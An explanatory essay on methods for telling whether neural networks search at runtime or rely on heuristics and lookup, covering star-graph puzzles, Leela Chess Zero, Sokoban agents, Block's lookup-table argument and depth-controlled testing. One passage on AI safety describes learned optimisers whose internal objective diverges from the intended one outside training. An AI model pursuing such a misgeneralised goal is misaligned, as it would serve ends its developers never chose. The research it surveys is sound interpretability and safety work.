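# How to tell whether a neural network searches or relies on heuristics and lookup

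## What search, heuristics and lookup mean inside a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well, but nobody writes down the procedure the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. A network that plays strong chess may work out where a move leads before it outputs that move, or it may rely on learned patterns that pick out good moves without looking ahead. On familiar positions the moves look the same in both cases, so researchers need exact terms and some way of looking inside the network to tell which it is doing.

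### One small puzzle

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a puzzle small enough to illustrate all the terms. In a star graph, several arms of equal length leave a centre node. The input lists the graph's edges in random order, then gives the centre and the goal, which is the far end of one arm. The network must write the path from the centre to the goal, and only the first step is hard.

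Take two arms, each five nodes long if the shared centre counts as one of the five. The centre is node 17. One arm runs 17, 42, 8, 63, 5 and the other runs 17, 31, 90, 12, 77. The network receives the edges shuffled:

(90,12) (17,42) (63,5) (17,31) (8,63) (12,77) (42,8) (31,90)

The goal is 77, so the right first step is 31.

A *lookup table* stores an answer for each input. If the graph never changed, the table would need only two entries, 31 for goal 77 and 42 for goal 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan prevented this by giving every graph new labels from the numbers below 100. A graph of this size then has about 3 × 10²² possible inputs, and they trained on 200,000. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) instead describes a setup in which all the examples come from one fixed star graph. The network learns the edges in training, and the prompt contains only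 the end of an arm. A right answer there may be recall. An informative test would use an arm that had appeared in training only as separate edges.

A *heuristic* is a rule that maps features of the current input to an answer without working out consequences. If every training list put the goal's arm first, the rule "answer with the first node listed next to the centre" would always be right in training. On the shuffled list above, it gives the wrong answer, 42, and over many shuffled lists it is right half the time.

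When Bachmann and Nagarajan shuffled their edges, the networks learned a different heuristic. In ordinary training, a network sees the correct path so far and predicts the next node. After the first step, it can find the edge that starts at the latest node and copy the other end. The follow-up study *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this rule needs only superficial information about single edges, not the graph's structure. The networks learned the rule almost perfectly but chose the first step at chance, which is one in two with two arms. Scored node by node, with the correct path supplied each time, such a network would get 87.5% on the two-arm graph without using the goal. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write the path backwards from the goal, even small ones trained from scratch solved the task.

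*Runtime search* is computation that, while the network is answering, generates several candidate courses of action, evaluates their consequences and compares them to choose the output. On the example, a network that searches would follow 42 to its end at 5, follow 31 to its end at 77, compare both ends with the goal and output 31. Only the last node of each arm shows whether the arm leads to the goal, so the *required look-ahead depth*, the number of future steps a solver must examine to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, is four. The sequence 31, 90, 12, 77 is a *plan* if the network represents it and the representation influences the first step. *Look-ahead* means using a representation of future moves or states to choose the present output. It is weaker than search because it requires only one line of play.

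A solver can also work backward from the goal, 77. The only edge into 77 comes from 12, the only edge into 12 from 90, and the only edge into 90 from 31, which is next to the centre. A network could solve every star graph this way without comparing candidates, so the method is look-ahead by the stricter definition, though textbooks would call it backward search.

### Why the terms shade into each other

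A heuristic can cover several moves at once. A chess network might store a familiar sacrifice, the forced reply and the checkmate as one *multi-move pattern*, which resembles look-ahead in positions that fit the pattern and fails elsewhere. Conversely, a network can run a search algorithm and still be as narrow as a lookup table. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) describes a network whose weights carry out A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* repeatedly expands the state with the lowest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining. The network builds a search tree in an external memory, but its designers compiled the weights for one fixed graph, with one start and one goal, so it is no more general than a table with one entry.

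A network can score many options without searching. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a chess network can do the same for every legal move. A heuristic can produce such scores. They count as the result of search only if the network computes them by working out where the options lead.

Search depends on heuristics because the number of possible futures usually grows too fast to examine them all. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) reports that A*, limited to 1,000 states, solved 2% of test 2×2 Rubik's Cubes with no estimate of the remaining distance and 58% with an estimate from a neural network. A network trained in the standard way, to minimise its average error, raised that to 74% but overestimated the distance on 24% of states, and an overestimate can make A* return a path longer than the shortest. So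 finding a heuristic inside a network is not evidence against search, since the heuristic may be what makes the search feasible.

### How much search fits into one forward pass

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes new ones and passes them on. These numbers, called *activations*, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A *forward pass* is one run through all the layers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a separate set of activations for each token, which is typically a word or part of one. Its *attention heads* move information between tokens. Each head computes how strongly every token should draw on every other, and researchers can use these strengths to map where information may have travelled.

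Within a forward pass, information in a transformer only moves up through the layers. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an Alignment Forum essay, points out that this strictly limits the number of consecutive steps behind any one prediction. A layer also cannot pass its result back to itself, so if a search has to evaluate positions at five successive stages, training has to build the evaluation five times, in different layers.

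A transformer can trace a path by more than one step per layer. On the star graph, it can first link every node to the one before it. In the next round, it replaces each node's link with its predecessor's link, which points two steps back, and one round later the links point four steps back. The distance doubles each round, so ten doublings would cover an arm of 1,000 edges. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can decide whether a path joins two nodes of a graph if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size.

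These results show what a network could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments in which transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew. The doubling trick also needs the whole graph in the input. A chess network's input doesn't list the positions reachable from the current one, and their number multiplies with every move. Any search inside a single pass of a chess network therefore has to be shallow or very selective.

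### Search written out, and search by an outside program

A language model can get around the cap by writing out intermediate results, because each token it writes becomes input to another forward pass and so acts as extra depth. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that a transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate steps can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. The length of the reasoning matters more here than the number of attempts. *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers the problem of deciding which of two nodes in a graph is connected to a given start node. One chain of reasoning whose length grows polynomially with the size of the graph solves it, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance, again assuming a conjecture from complexity theory.

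The search can also run in ordinary software around the network. In the Rubik's Cube experiment, a conventional A* program kept the list of states and chose which to expand, while the network only supplied distance estimates. We can tell that such a system searches without inspecting the network, because a programmer wrote the search. The disputed cases are networks that produce good answers in a single forward pass, or recurrent networks that do so through internal computation between moves.

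### The basic tools

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations. On the star graph, a probe might be trained to read the first node of the goal's arm before the network has output anything. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a chess network in which a probe for "king safety" might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board.

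*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input, to test whether the output depends on them. Suppose we run the example with goal 77 and again with goal 5, then copy the activations at one token from the goal-5 run into the goal-77 run. If the answer changes from 31 to 42, those activations carried the information that determined it. The two inputs should differ only in the detail being tested, because very different inputs change nearly every activation and the result then means little.

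*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, to test what the component does in the network. The component can be a whole attention head or a single number in a head's attention map. Almost any large enough ablation hurts performance, so the informative comparison is with an ablation of similar size elsewhere in the network.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations to make the network represent something of the experimenter's choosing. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, took the vector from a probe. If h is the list of activations, p the probe's weights and α the reading they wanted, they replaced h with

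h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p),

which is the smallest change that brings the probe's reading h·p up to α. The size of the push matters. When they added a fixed multiple of p instead, the network began to choose actions at random.

### Two much-studied networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that tries out continuations and gathers statistics on them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used only the policy network, the part that takes in one position and gives a probability for every legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, which makes it unusually easy to inspect because experimenters can examine what it stores for a given square. With one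 forward pass per move, it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Its training data came from tree searches run with an earlier model, so it was trained to reproduce the results of a search in one pass. It could have learned to do this through internal look-ahead or very good heuristics.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes apparent. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, a class for which nobody knows an efficient method. Researchers usually study a recurrent agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine consecutive layers of computation, and carries its activations over to the next move. Those activations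 form a grid that matches the board. The agent is model-free, meaning it learned from rewards and has no built-in component for predicting the effects of its actions.

The groups that studied this agent's internals used different standards. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan from a search algorithm, which must consider many plans and pick the one it evaluates as best. Evidence that an agent meets the standard for planning could therefore leave open whether it searches.

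### Why researchers ask, and whether the question is clear enough

Knowing whether a network searches or relies on heuristics helps predict how it will perform on new problems. Heuristics come from the training cases and may fail on new ones, while a search algorithm with enough computing time generalizes well to unfamiliar problems. Good scores on familiar problems do not show which outcome to expect.

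The other reason is safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser by this definition, because it was the designer who searched for a shape that would keep water in. Training might produce an optimiser whose objective matches the intended one on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. An agent with only maze heuristics would be more likely to get lost, which is a less worrying failure. Hubinger and colleagues concede in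 a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define" and said the paper had settled on a mechanistic definition based on internal search. NicholasKees and janus doubt that "search" is much clearer. Most people agree that A* and Monte Carlo tree search qualify, but they disagree about natural selection and the gradient descent that trains networks. Human problem-solving also fits the standard picture badly. Chess masters see groups of pieces as single units, and before considering any moves, they may look for threats that any good plan has to deal with. If a network worked this way, its candidates would not be moves, and a probe for candidate moves would miss them.

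A definition of search that covers generating and discarding guesses, adjusting one solution in small steps, and repeatedly halving a range of options is too broad to help an experimenter decide where to look. A forward pass also has a fixed number of steps, so any open-ended search a transformer learns must be an approximation built from heuristics, perhaps with no single goal. These points suggest that it makes more sense to look for the parts of search, such as a step that generates options or one that compares them, than for search as a whole.

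That objection is fair if the question is only "does this network search?", but it has less force once the experimenters commit to one form of search in advance. In AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner says that the chess team would ideally have found a clear search tree but settled for the broader claim that the network represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. Interventions can test a claim like that, but a negative result rules out only the form the experimenters looked for.

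## What passing a finite set of tests can and cannot show

The simplest way to test a network is to give it problems and mark the answers. But very different internal processes can give the same answers to any finite set of problems. Philosophers examined the extreme case decades ago when debating the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine.

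### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to typed messages. A person can type only so many words in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team recording on tape every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say.

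The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, including remarks the judge never makes. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

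To test whether a network searches, we need only the weaker point that a lookup table and a thinker can give the same replies. Block calls his machine a "string-searcher", but it does no search at runtime because it retrieves stored replies without working out where they would lead. He also describes a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliant chess without evaluating any position. Similarly, a chess network that had stored the results of an earlier tree search would play moves found by search without searching during the game.

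### What such a table would have to be

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's diagnosis and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. If he is right, a tester might be able to expose a table from its behaviour alone. The tester could try continuing the conversation past the end of the table, since a machine built for one hour has nothing to type in the sixty-first minute. Block answers the time-limit objection by arguing that programmers could build a table for any fixed length, and that no human could keep talking for 500 years either.

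The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) considered how large the table would have to be in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Even after limiting each of the judge's remarks to 500 characters, mostly drawn from the 10,000 most common words, he estimated about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. Over fifty turns, the number of possible sequences of remarks is that figure raised to the fiftieth power. For comparison, he puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle.

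McDermott also insists that the table must be complete. A judge might type "My name is Pradeep" and later ask for the name, so a pure table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program could instead store the name and use a single branch for everyone, but then it would no longer just be looking up replies. In his view, programmers who use such tricks to shrink the table are doing AI research badly.

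In his main argument, McDermott derives the table from a program that models Aunt Bertha and repeats a cycle of reading a remark, updating its beliefs and replying. The conversation lasts only an hour, which limits the number of cycles, so a mechanical procedure can write out each one separately, add a branch for every remark the judge might type, and compute in advance everything that follows on that branch. After enough of these steps, only a giant table remains. The replies stay the same throughout, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent. So he thinks Block has not shown that the table lacks intelligence.

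Runtime search is an easier case than intelligence because its definition specifies when the computation happens. Someone could run a search on every possible star graph and store the first steps in a table. The table would contain the results of those searches but would not search when given a graph. Someone could also stop McDermott's procedure halfway, leaving a program that looks up some things and computes others. A trained network could be a mixture of this kind.

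### How a size limit rules out the table

Block estimated that his machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded conversations. He said this didn't affect his argument, because a merely possible machine was enough to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence. Size does matter when testing an actual network, because the network has a known amount of storage.

Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains the difference using complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem needs grow with its size. If two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits, a table of every possible exchange is finite, so some program could in principle pass the test. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson directs this argument at the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that computers cannot match human understanding. Aaronson argues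 that anyone who thinks a computer could never pass has to base the case on time and memory, because the table shows that the task is computable. He also reports the view that a program compact enough to exist would need abstract concepts and an ability to reason, but he declines to take a side.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber uses the size limit to defend the Turing test. He proposes that an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly in general without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's machine fails this condition. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument defeats the test.

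His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), calculates how long a conversation a memorizing machine could cover. Shieber assumes that speech carries 5 bits per word at 200 words a minute, or about 16.7 bits per second. A store of S bits can then cover log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds of conversation. A store about 7 billion light years in radius, with one bit in every cubic Planck length, would cover about 37 seconds. Making the radius ten times larger would add 0.6 seconds. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius would cover 5.6 seconds. By the same formula, a network with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each, which can hold 1.6 × 10⁹ bits, would cover less than two seconds, or about six words.

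Block anticipated a condition of this kind and regarded it as a concession, because a limit on storage is already a fact about the inside of the system. He is right about that, but this fact is easy to get for a neural network, since anyone with the weights can count them.

The same calculation works for star graphs. A graph with two arms of five nodes each, not counting the centre this time, has eleven nodes. If their names are drawn from a list of 50, there are 50 choices for the centre, 49 for the next node and so on down to 40, which gives 50 × 49 × … × 40, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ versions. This counts each combination of graph and goal once, regardless of the order of the edges. A table would need at least one bit per version to record which of the centre's two neighbours is the right first step.

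| Nodes per arm, without the centre | Versions | One-bit table compared with 1.6 × 10⁹ bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁸ | fits in 16% of the store |
| 3 | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | about 310 times too large |
| 4 | 9.1 × 10¹⁴ | about 570,000 times too large |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | about 930 million times too large |

A full table is therefore impossible for the larger graphs, but it would fit easily for the smallest ones. Even on the largest graphs, a network could store its training set. Each example takes about 63 bits to record the eleven names and the answer, so the 200,000 examples Bachmann and Nagarajan used would need less than 1% of the network's storage. If the test reuses those examples, a perfect score does not rule out lookup.

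### Why a compact shortcut escapes the limit

The size argument rules out only a table that stores each answer separately. A network with 1.6 × 10⁹ bits of weights can compute at most 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10⁹ different functions. There are vastly more ways to fill in the table for the largest graph, so a network of that size cannot reproduce most of them. But the argument doesn't rule out the correct table, because a few lines of code that trace the path can generate every entry. It doesn't rule out a poor rule either, since that can be just as short.

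Suppose a rule gives each of the 50 names a score and picks whichever neighbour of the centre scores higher. With 16-bit scores, the rule takes 800 bits, so the network's weights have room for two million such rules. Each one gives an answer for all 1.5 × 10¹⁸ versions of the puzzle. If the names are random, such a rule is right half the time. It would do better if the program that generated the puzzles tended to reuse certain names at the start of the goal's arm.

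Block himself described a similar machine, which might combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks". This could be enough because the machine would only have to match ordinary people, who get confused, bored and distracted. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's chat program ELIZA, which looked for keywords. If someone mentioned a father, it might answer, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" One such rule covers every sentence containing its keyword, so it replaces an enormous number of table entries.

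McDermott points out that nobody has built such a mixture that could survive a serious Turing test. His objection is much weaker for puzzles and board games, where the inputs are far narrower than in conversation and often share regularities that a rule can exploit. For most trained networks, the serious alternative to search is therefore a limited, though possibly large, set of heuristics combined with some memorised cases. Showing that a complete lookup table would not fit in the network does not rule out this combination.

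A tester also cannot expect a proof that no compact shortcut exists. Aaronson sees little hope of proving that every program that passes the Turing test needs exponential resources, even if this is true, because theorists cannot yet prove much better-defined conjectures of the same kind, such as P ≠ NP. In practice, testers have to think of the likely shortcuts and check each one.

### What a run of correct answers establishes

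Random sampling shows how often a network fails, whatever process it uses. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of answering all n independent random tests correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 0.05 when p is almost exactly 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This means that a network with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the network has a 95% chance of using a reliable method.

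If a network passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. With 3,000 tests, it is about 0.1%. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The bound assumes that the tests are independent. Ten rewordings of one puzzle don't count as ten independent tests, because a network that has memorised the puzzle may get all ten right.

Shieber uses the same reasoning to infer a general capacity from a sample of conversation. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. After enough throws, the share of darts that land on red is close to the share of the board that is red. Suppose a system has the capacity if it can handle at least half of all inputs, and passes if it gets more than three quarters of k random tests right. Then the chance that a system without the capacity passes is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about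 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

These figures apply only to the distribution from which the tester draws. A network that answers with the first neighbour listed would pass 10,000 tests from a generator that always puts the goal's arm first. That result bounds its failure rate on tests from that generator at 0.03%, but the bound does not apply to shuffled lists. More tests from the same generator would tighten the bound without revealing the shortcut.

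A random test can miss rare failures even when the distribution includes them. If one puzzle in 1,000 requires real search and the network fails all of those and no others, it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random puzzles. Drawing 300 puzzles from the rare kind alone would expose the failure. This is a reason to report results separately for different kinds of problem, for example by required look-ahead depth.

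### Aiming the tests at a named rival

A tester who has named a specific shortcut needs far fewer tests to rule it out. A network that always answers with the first neighbour listed has an even chance of being right on each shuffled graph, so its chance of getting 20 in a row right is about one in a million. Passing those 20 tests is stronger evidence against the shortcut than passing 10,000 on which the shortcut and a search would give the same answer. A useful report therefore includes the network's storage limit, the heuristics that the tests could have caught, and how the test inputs differ from the training data. A reader can then propose a shortcut the tester missed and work out whether a network using it would have passed.

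Well-designed puzzles can rule out whole families of shortcuts at once. In a two-armed star graph with random names and shuffled edges, a rule that ignores the last edge of both arms cannot connect the goal to either neighbour of the centre, so it can only guess the first step. A near-perfect score on thousands of new graphs of this kind would be strong evidence that the network connects the goal to the first step through the edges in between.

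On every star graph, tracing back from the goal gives the same first step as searching through both arms. Correct answers therefore can't show which method the network uses, no matter how many there are, so a tester who needs to know has to examine the network's activations.

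## Measuring accuracy as the required look-ahead grows

Plotting a network's accuracy against the look-ahead depth each item requires can distinguish between explanations that predict the same average accuracy. Stored answers, surface heuristics and step-by-step look-ahead should produce different curves, but only if nothing else about the items changes as the required depth increases.

### Building the items

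The length of the solution is a poor measure of look-ahead depth. If the path to the goal is 20 edges long but the only wrong turn at the start hits a dead end after two, a solver needs to look only two steps ahead to choose correctly. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar et al., 2024) therefore defines depth as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is smaller. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) computes depth for any directed graph by exploring outward from the start, one step per round, and tracking which first steps lead to each node. The exploration stops when every remaining route to the goal begins with the same first step, and the depth is the number of rounds completed.

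When Saparov and colleagues sampled 10 million random graphs of 41 nodes, most had a depth of one or two, and depths above six were extremely rare. A network could score well on such graphs without looking three steps ahead. So they built graphs with a chosen depth, starting with a chain from the start to the goal and adding wrong branches at least as long. To stop the start from being identifiable as the only node with no edge leading into it, they added a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with varied connections, then shuffled the labels. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) likewise randomises the graph and the choice of start and goal, so that memorised answers don't help.

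Deeper items also tend to be longer, and a network may fail on them because of their length alone. On a star graph, a tester can keep the length constant by fixing the arms and moving the goal. With two arms of ten nodes each beyond the centre, and every edge written in the outward direction, the input always has 20 edges. A goal on the third node gives depth three and a goal on the tenth gives depth ten, while the number of choices and the format stay the same. Depths one and two are too easy to include, because at depth one the goal is itself the answer, and at depth two the network only has to copy the node listed next to the goal.

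Before testing the network, it makes sense to try simple rules such as "pick the neighbour listed first" or "pick the neighbour with more edges" on the same items, along with a solver that stops one step short of the required depth. If any of these beats chance at depth ten, the items do not measure ten steps of look-ahead. Each depth also needs enough items, because sampling error can move an accuracy near 50% by about ten percentage points in either direction with 100 items, and by about three with 1,000.

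### The curve each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a task offers three options at every step, so there are 3ᵈ possible lines of d steps, and the right answer depends on the whole line. If a network works through the line step by step, with an independent chance r of getting each step right, it succeeds with probability rᵈ. When r is 97%, its accuracy is 94% at depth 2 and 74% at depth 10.

A lookup table with 10,000 entries can hold all 6,561 cases at depth 8, but only 17% of the 59,049 cases at depth 10 and 2% of those at depth 12. A surface heuristic has the same accuracy at every depth, because the features it relies on don't change with depth.

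| Depth | Look-ahead, 97% reliable per step | Table of 10,000 entries | Surface heuristic (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | 78% | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | 76% | 51% | 60% |
| 10 | 74% | 17% | 60% |
| 12 | 69% | 2% | 60% |

The table's figures assume that all its entries are used for a single depth. If the table has to cover all depths, the cases at depths 1 through 8 take up 9,840 entries. That leaves 160 for the 19,683 cases at depth 9, so the curve drops almost straight down between depths 8 and 9.

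The figures for look-ahead and for the lookup table also leave out lucky guesses. A table that covers 17% of cases and guesses among three options on the rest would score about 45%. To remove the guesses, the tester can convert accuracy into a skill score,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of options. Perfect play scores 1 and guessing scores 0. Here the formula turns 45% back into 17%.

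Real curves can depart from these shapes. A network that has learned patterns three moves long might do well up to depth three and no better than its heuristics beyond that. If a network has a hard limit on consecutive steps, its accuracy would drop sharply past that limit, even if it made almost no errors before it.

A lookup table can also give a flat accuracy curve if the training data covered hard items as thoroughly as easy ones. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a likely case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, forced to answer without written reasoning, solved 80–90% of problems from several well-known mathematics collections, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. This suggests that it had memorised the answers. On problems from more obscure sources, its success rate fell smoothly as the estimated difficulty rose.

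The training data can also distort the curve in the other direction. Accuracy may fall with depth only because the training included few deep examples. Saparov and colleagues trained one network on ordinary random graphs, and it did badly at depth five even though some of its training graphs were that deep. A network of the same design, trained on equal shares of every depth, was nearly perfect on all of them. When the training graphs went no deeper than 12, the network could still handle depths 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

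### When a search gives the same curve as a table

A search with a limited budget can produce the same accuracy curve as a lookup table, so a collapse in accuracy at some depth is not evidence against search. Suppose only one of the 3ᵈ lines at depth d wins, and a search can check up to 10,000 lines in random order. At depth 8 it can check every line. At depth 10 it finds the winning line 17% of the time, and at depth 12, 2% of the time.

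To tell the two apart, the tester has to change something else, such as the amount of computation, while keeping the weights fixed. With three times the computation, the search checks every line at depth 9 and about half of them at depth 10, while the table does no better. The tester can instead vary the training data and keep the computation fixed. Storing three times as many cases moves the table's curve one step deeper. The search's curve should stay where it is, but extra training may improve the heuristic that chooses which lines to check, so this comparison is less conclusive.

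The choice of task can also help distinguish search from lookup. In a game, every extra step multiplies the number of lines of play, so a search and a table both grow quickly. In a star graph with three arms, adding a node to each arm gives a search only three more nodes to visit, but it multiplies the number of possible graphs a table would have to cover by more than 1,600 when the names come from a list of 50. A network that stays accurate as the arms grow is therefore hard to explain as a table.

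To vary the computation, the tester needs a network that can use more of it. Some recurrent agents can take extra thinking steps before they move. With a language model, the tester can insert meaningless filler tokens between the question and the answer. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems, and counting to 100 raised it from 47% to 59% on generated arithmetic. Several other models gained nothing, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% on the arithmetic.

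*Reading Between the Dots* provides evidence that some models use the filler to compute, rather than it just changing how they interpret the prompt. In the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, transplanting the stored activations at the filler positions from one example to another swapped the answers.

Even so, a gain from filler tokens is weak evidence of search. Information in a transformer moves only up through the layers, so filler tokens allow more parallel computation but no more consecutive steps. The extra computation could help a model search more branches, or equally help it do several sums at once. A search limited by computation would gain most at the depths where its accuracy had begun to fall, and hardly at all at shallow depths, where it already checks everything. That pattern would be better evidence of search than a higher average accuracy alone.

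### Chess problems with long and short mates

Chess puzzles seem to offer a ready measure of how far ahead a player must look, because composers label them by the number of moves to checkmate. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the pseudonymous blogger p.b. (2024) used such puzzles to challenge Jenner and colleagues, who had found evidence of look-ahead by intervening on Leela's activations. According to p.b., Leela could have learned multi-move patterns that give the same results.

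The test used a second output of the Leela network, its estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If Leela picks the first move of a forced mate because it has found the mate, it should also give White a high chance of winning, whereas it may give only a moderate chance if it picked the move by a heuristic.

The puzzles came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composed positions differ from those in ordinary games, so a failure to generalise should be easier to see. From 193,704 problems, p.b. removed those with invented rules and checked the rest with the chess engine Stockfish, which left 54,424. Many of these gave White an overwhelming advantage, so the only difficulty was finding the fastest win, which Leela was not trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer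 than ten moves.

Leela chose the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 puzzles. It solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, though a human solver or a search program would be expected to do the opposite. When it was right, it estimated White's winning chance at about 40%, regardless of the mate's length. When it was wrong, the estimate was about 30%, and p.b. thought that even this gap might come from other differences between the two groups of puzzles. The estimate tracked material, and when White had far fewer pieces, the average fell to nearly zero even in puzzles Leela solved.

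Jenner replied that the puzzles were probably so hard that Leela often couldn't work them out, but that it could still guess the first move if the move was natural enough. His team had tried to exclude such cases by keeping only puzzles in which a much weaker network gave the right move a probability below 5% and Leela gave it more than 50%. He predicted that on p.b.'s puzzles the weaker network would often give the first move a reasonable probability, and that Leela would be less confident and would get some of the later moves wrong. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

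The blogger had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected the objection that this would select puzzles transformers are bad at, and the test would then show that a bigger transformer is bad at them too. The blogger concedes that the results are consistent with Leela relying mostly on pattern recognition, with occasional help from look-ahead, but still concludes that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's skill.

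The data don't fully support that conclusion. The low winning estimates are good evidence that Leela had not found the mate in most of the puzzles it "solved", so those correct first moves shouldn't count as look-ahead. But the estimates are weak evidence about positions where Leela does find the win. The accuracy curve is harder to interpret because the puzzles differed in more than mate length. By p.b.'s own explanation, short mates probably have more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer later moves to make impressive. A mate can also be longer than the look-ahead needed to choose its first move. A player may see after two moves that a line wins the queen, and choose it without seeing the mate six moves later.

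A better version of the test would group the puzzles by the probability a weak network gives the right move, then compare long and short mates within each group. It would also require Leela to play the whole line correctly, so a lucky first move would help much less.

### Star graphs, one depth at a time

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) controlled depth much more tightly in *The Depth Ceiling*. They used star graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms. The goal was always at the end of an arm, and the network had to name only the first node on the way there. The node labels and edge order were random, and no test graph appeared in training. The researchers trained each network at a single depth, without showing it any intermediate steps, so it couldn't learn easy graphs first and build up to harder ones. They started at depth three and moved one step deeper whenever a model beat guessing for at least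 one of the five arm counts.

Their smallest network was a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs. They also fine-tuned four open-weight Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Arms solved at depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | not tested | not tested |
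| Qwen 2.5 7B | all | none | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | all | all | none | not tested |
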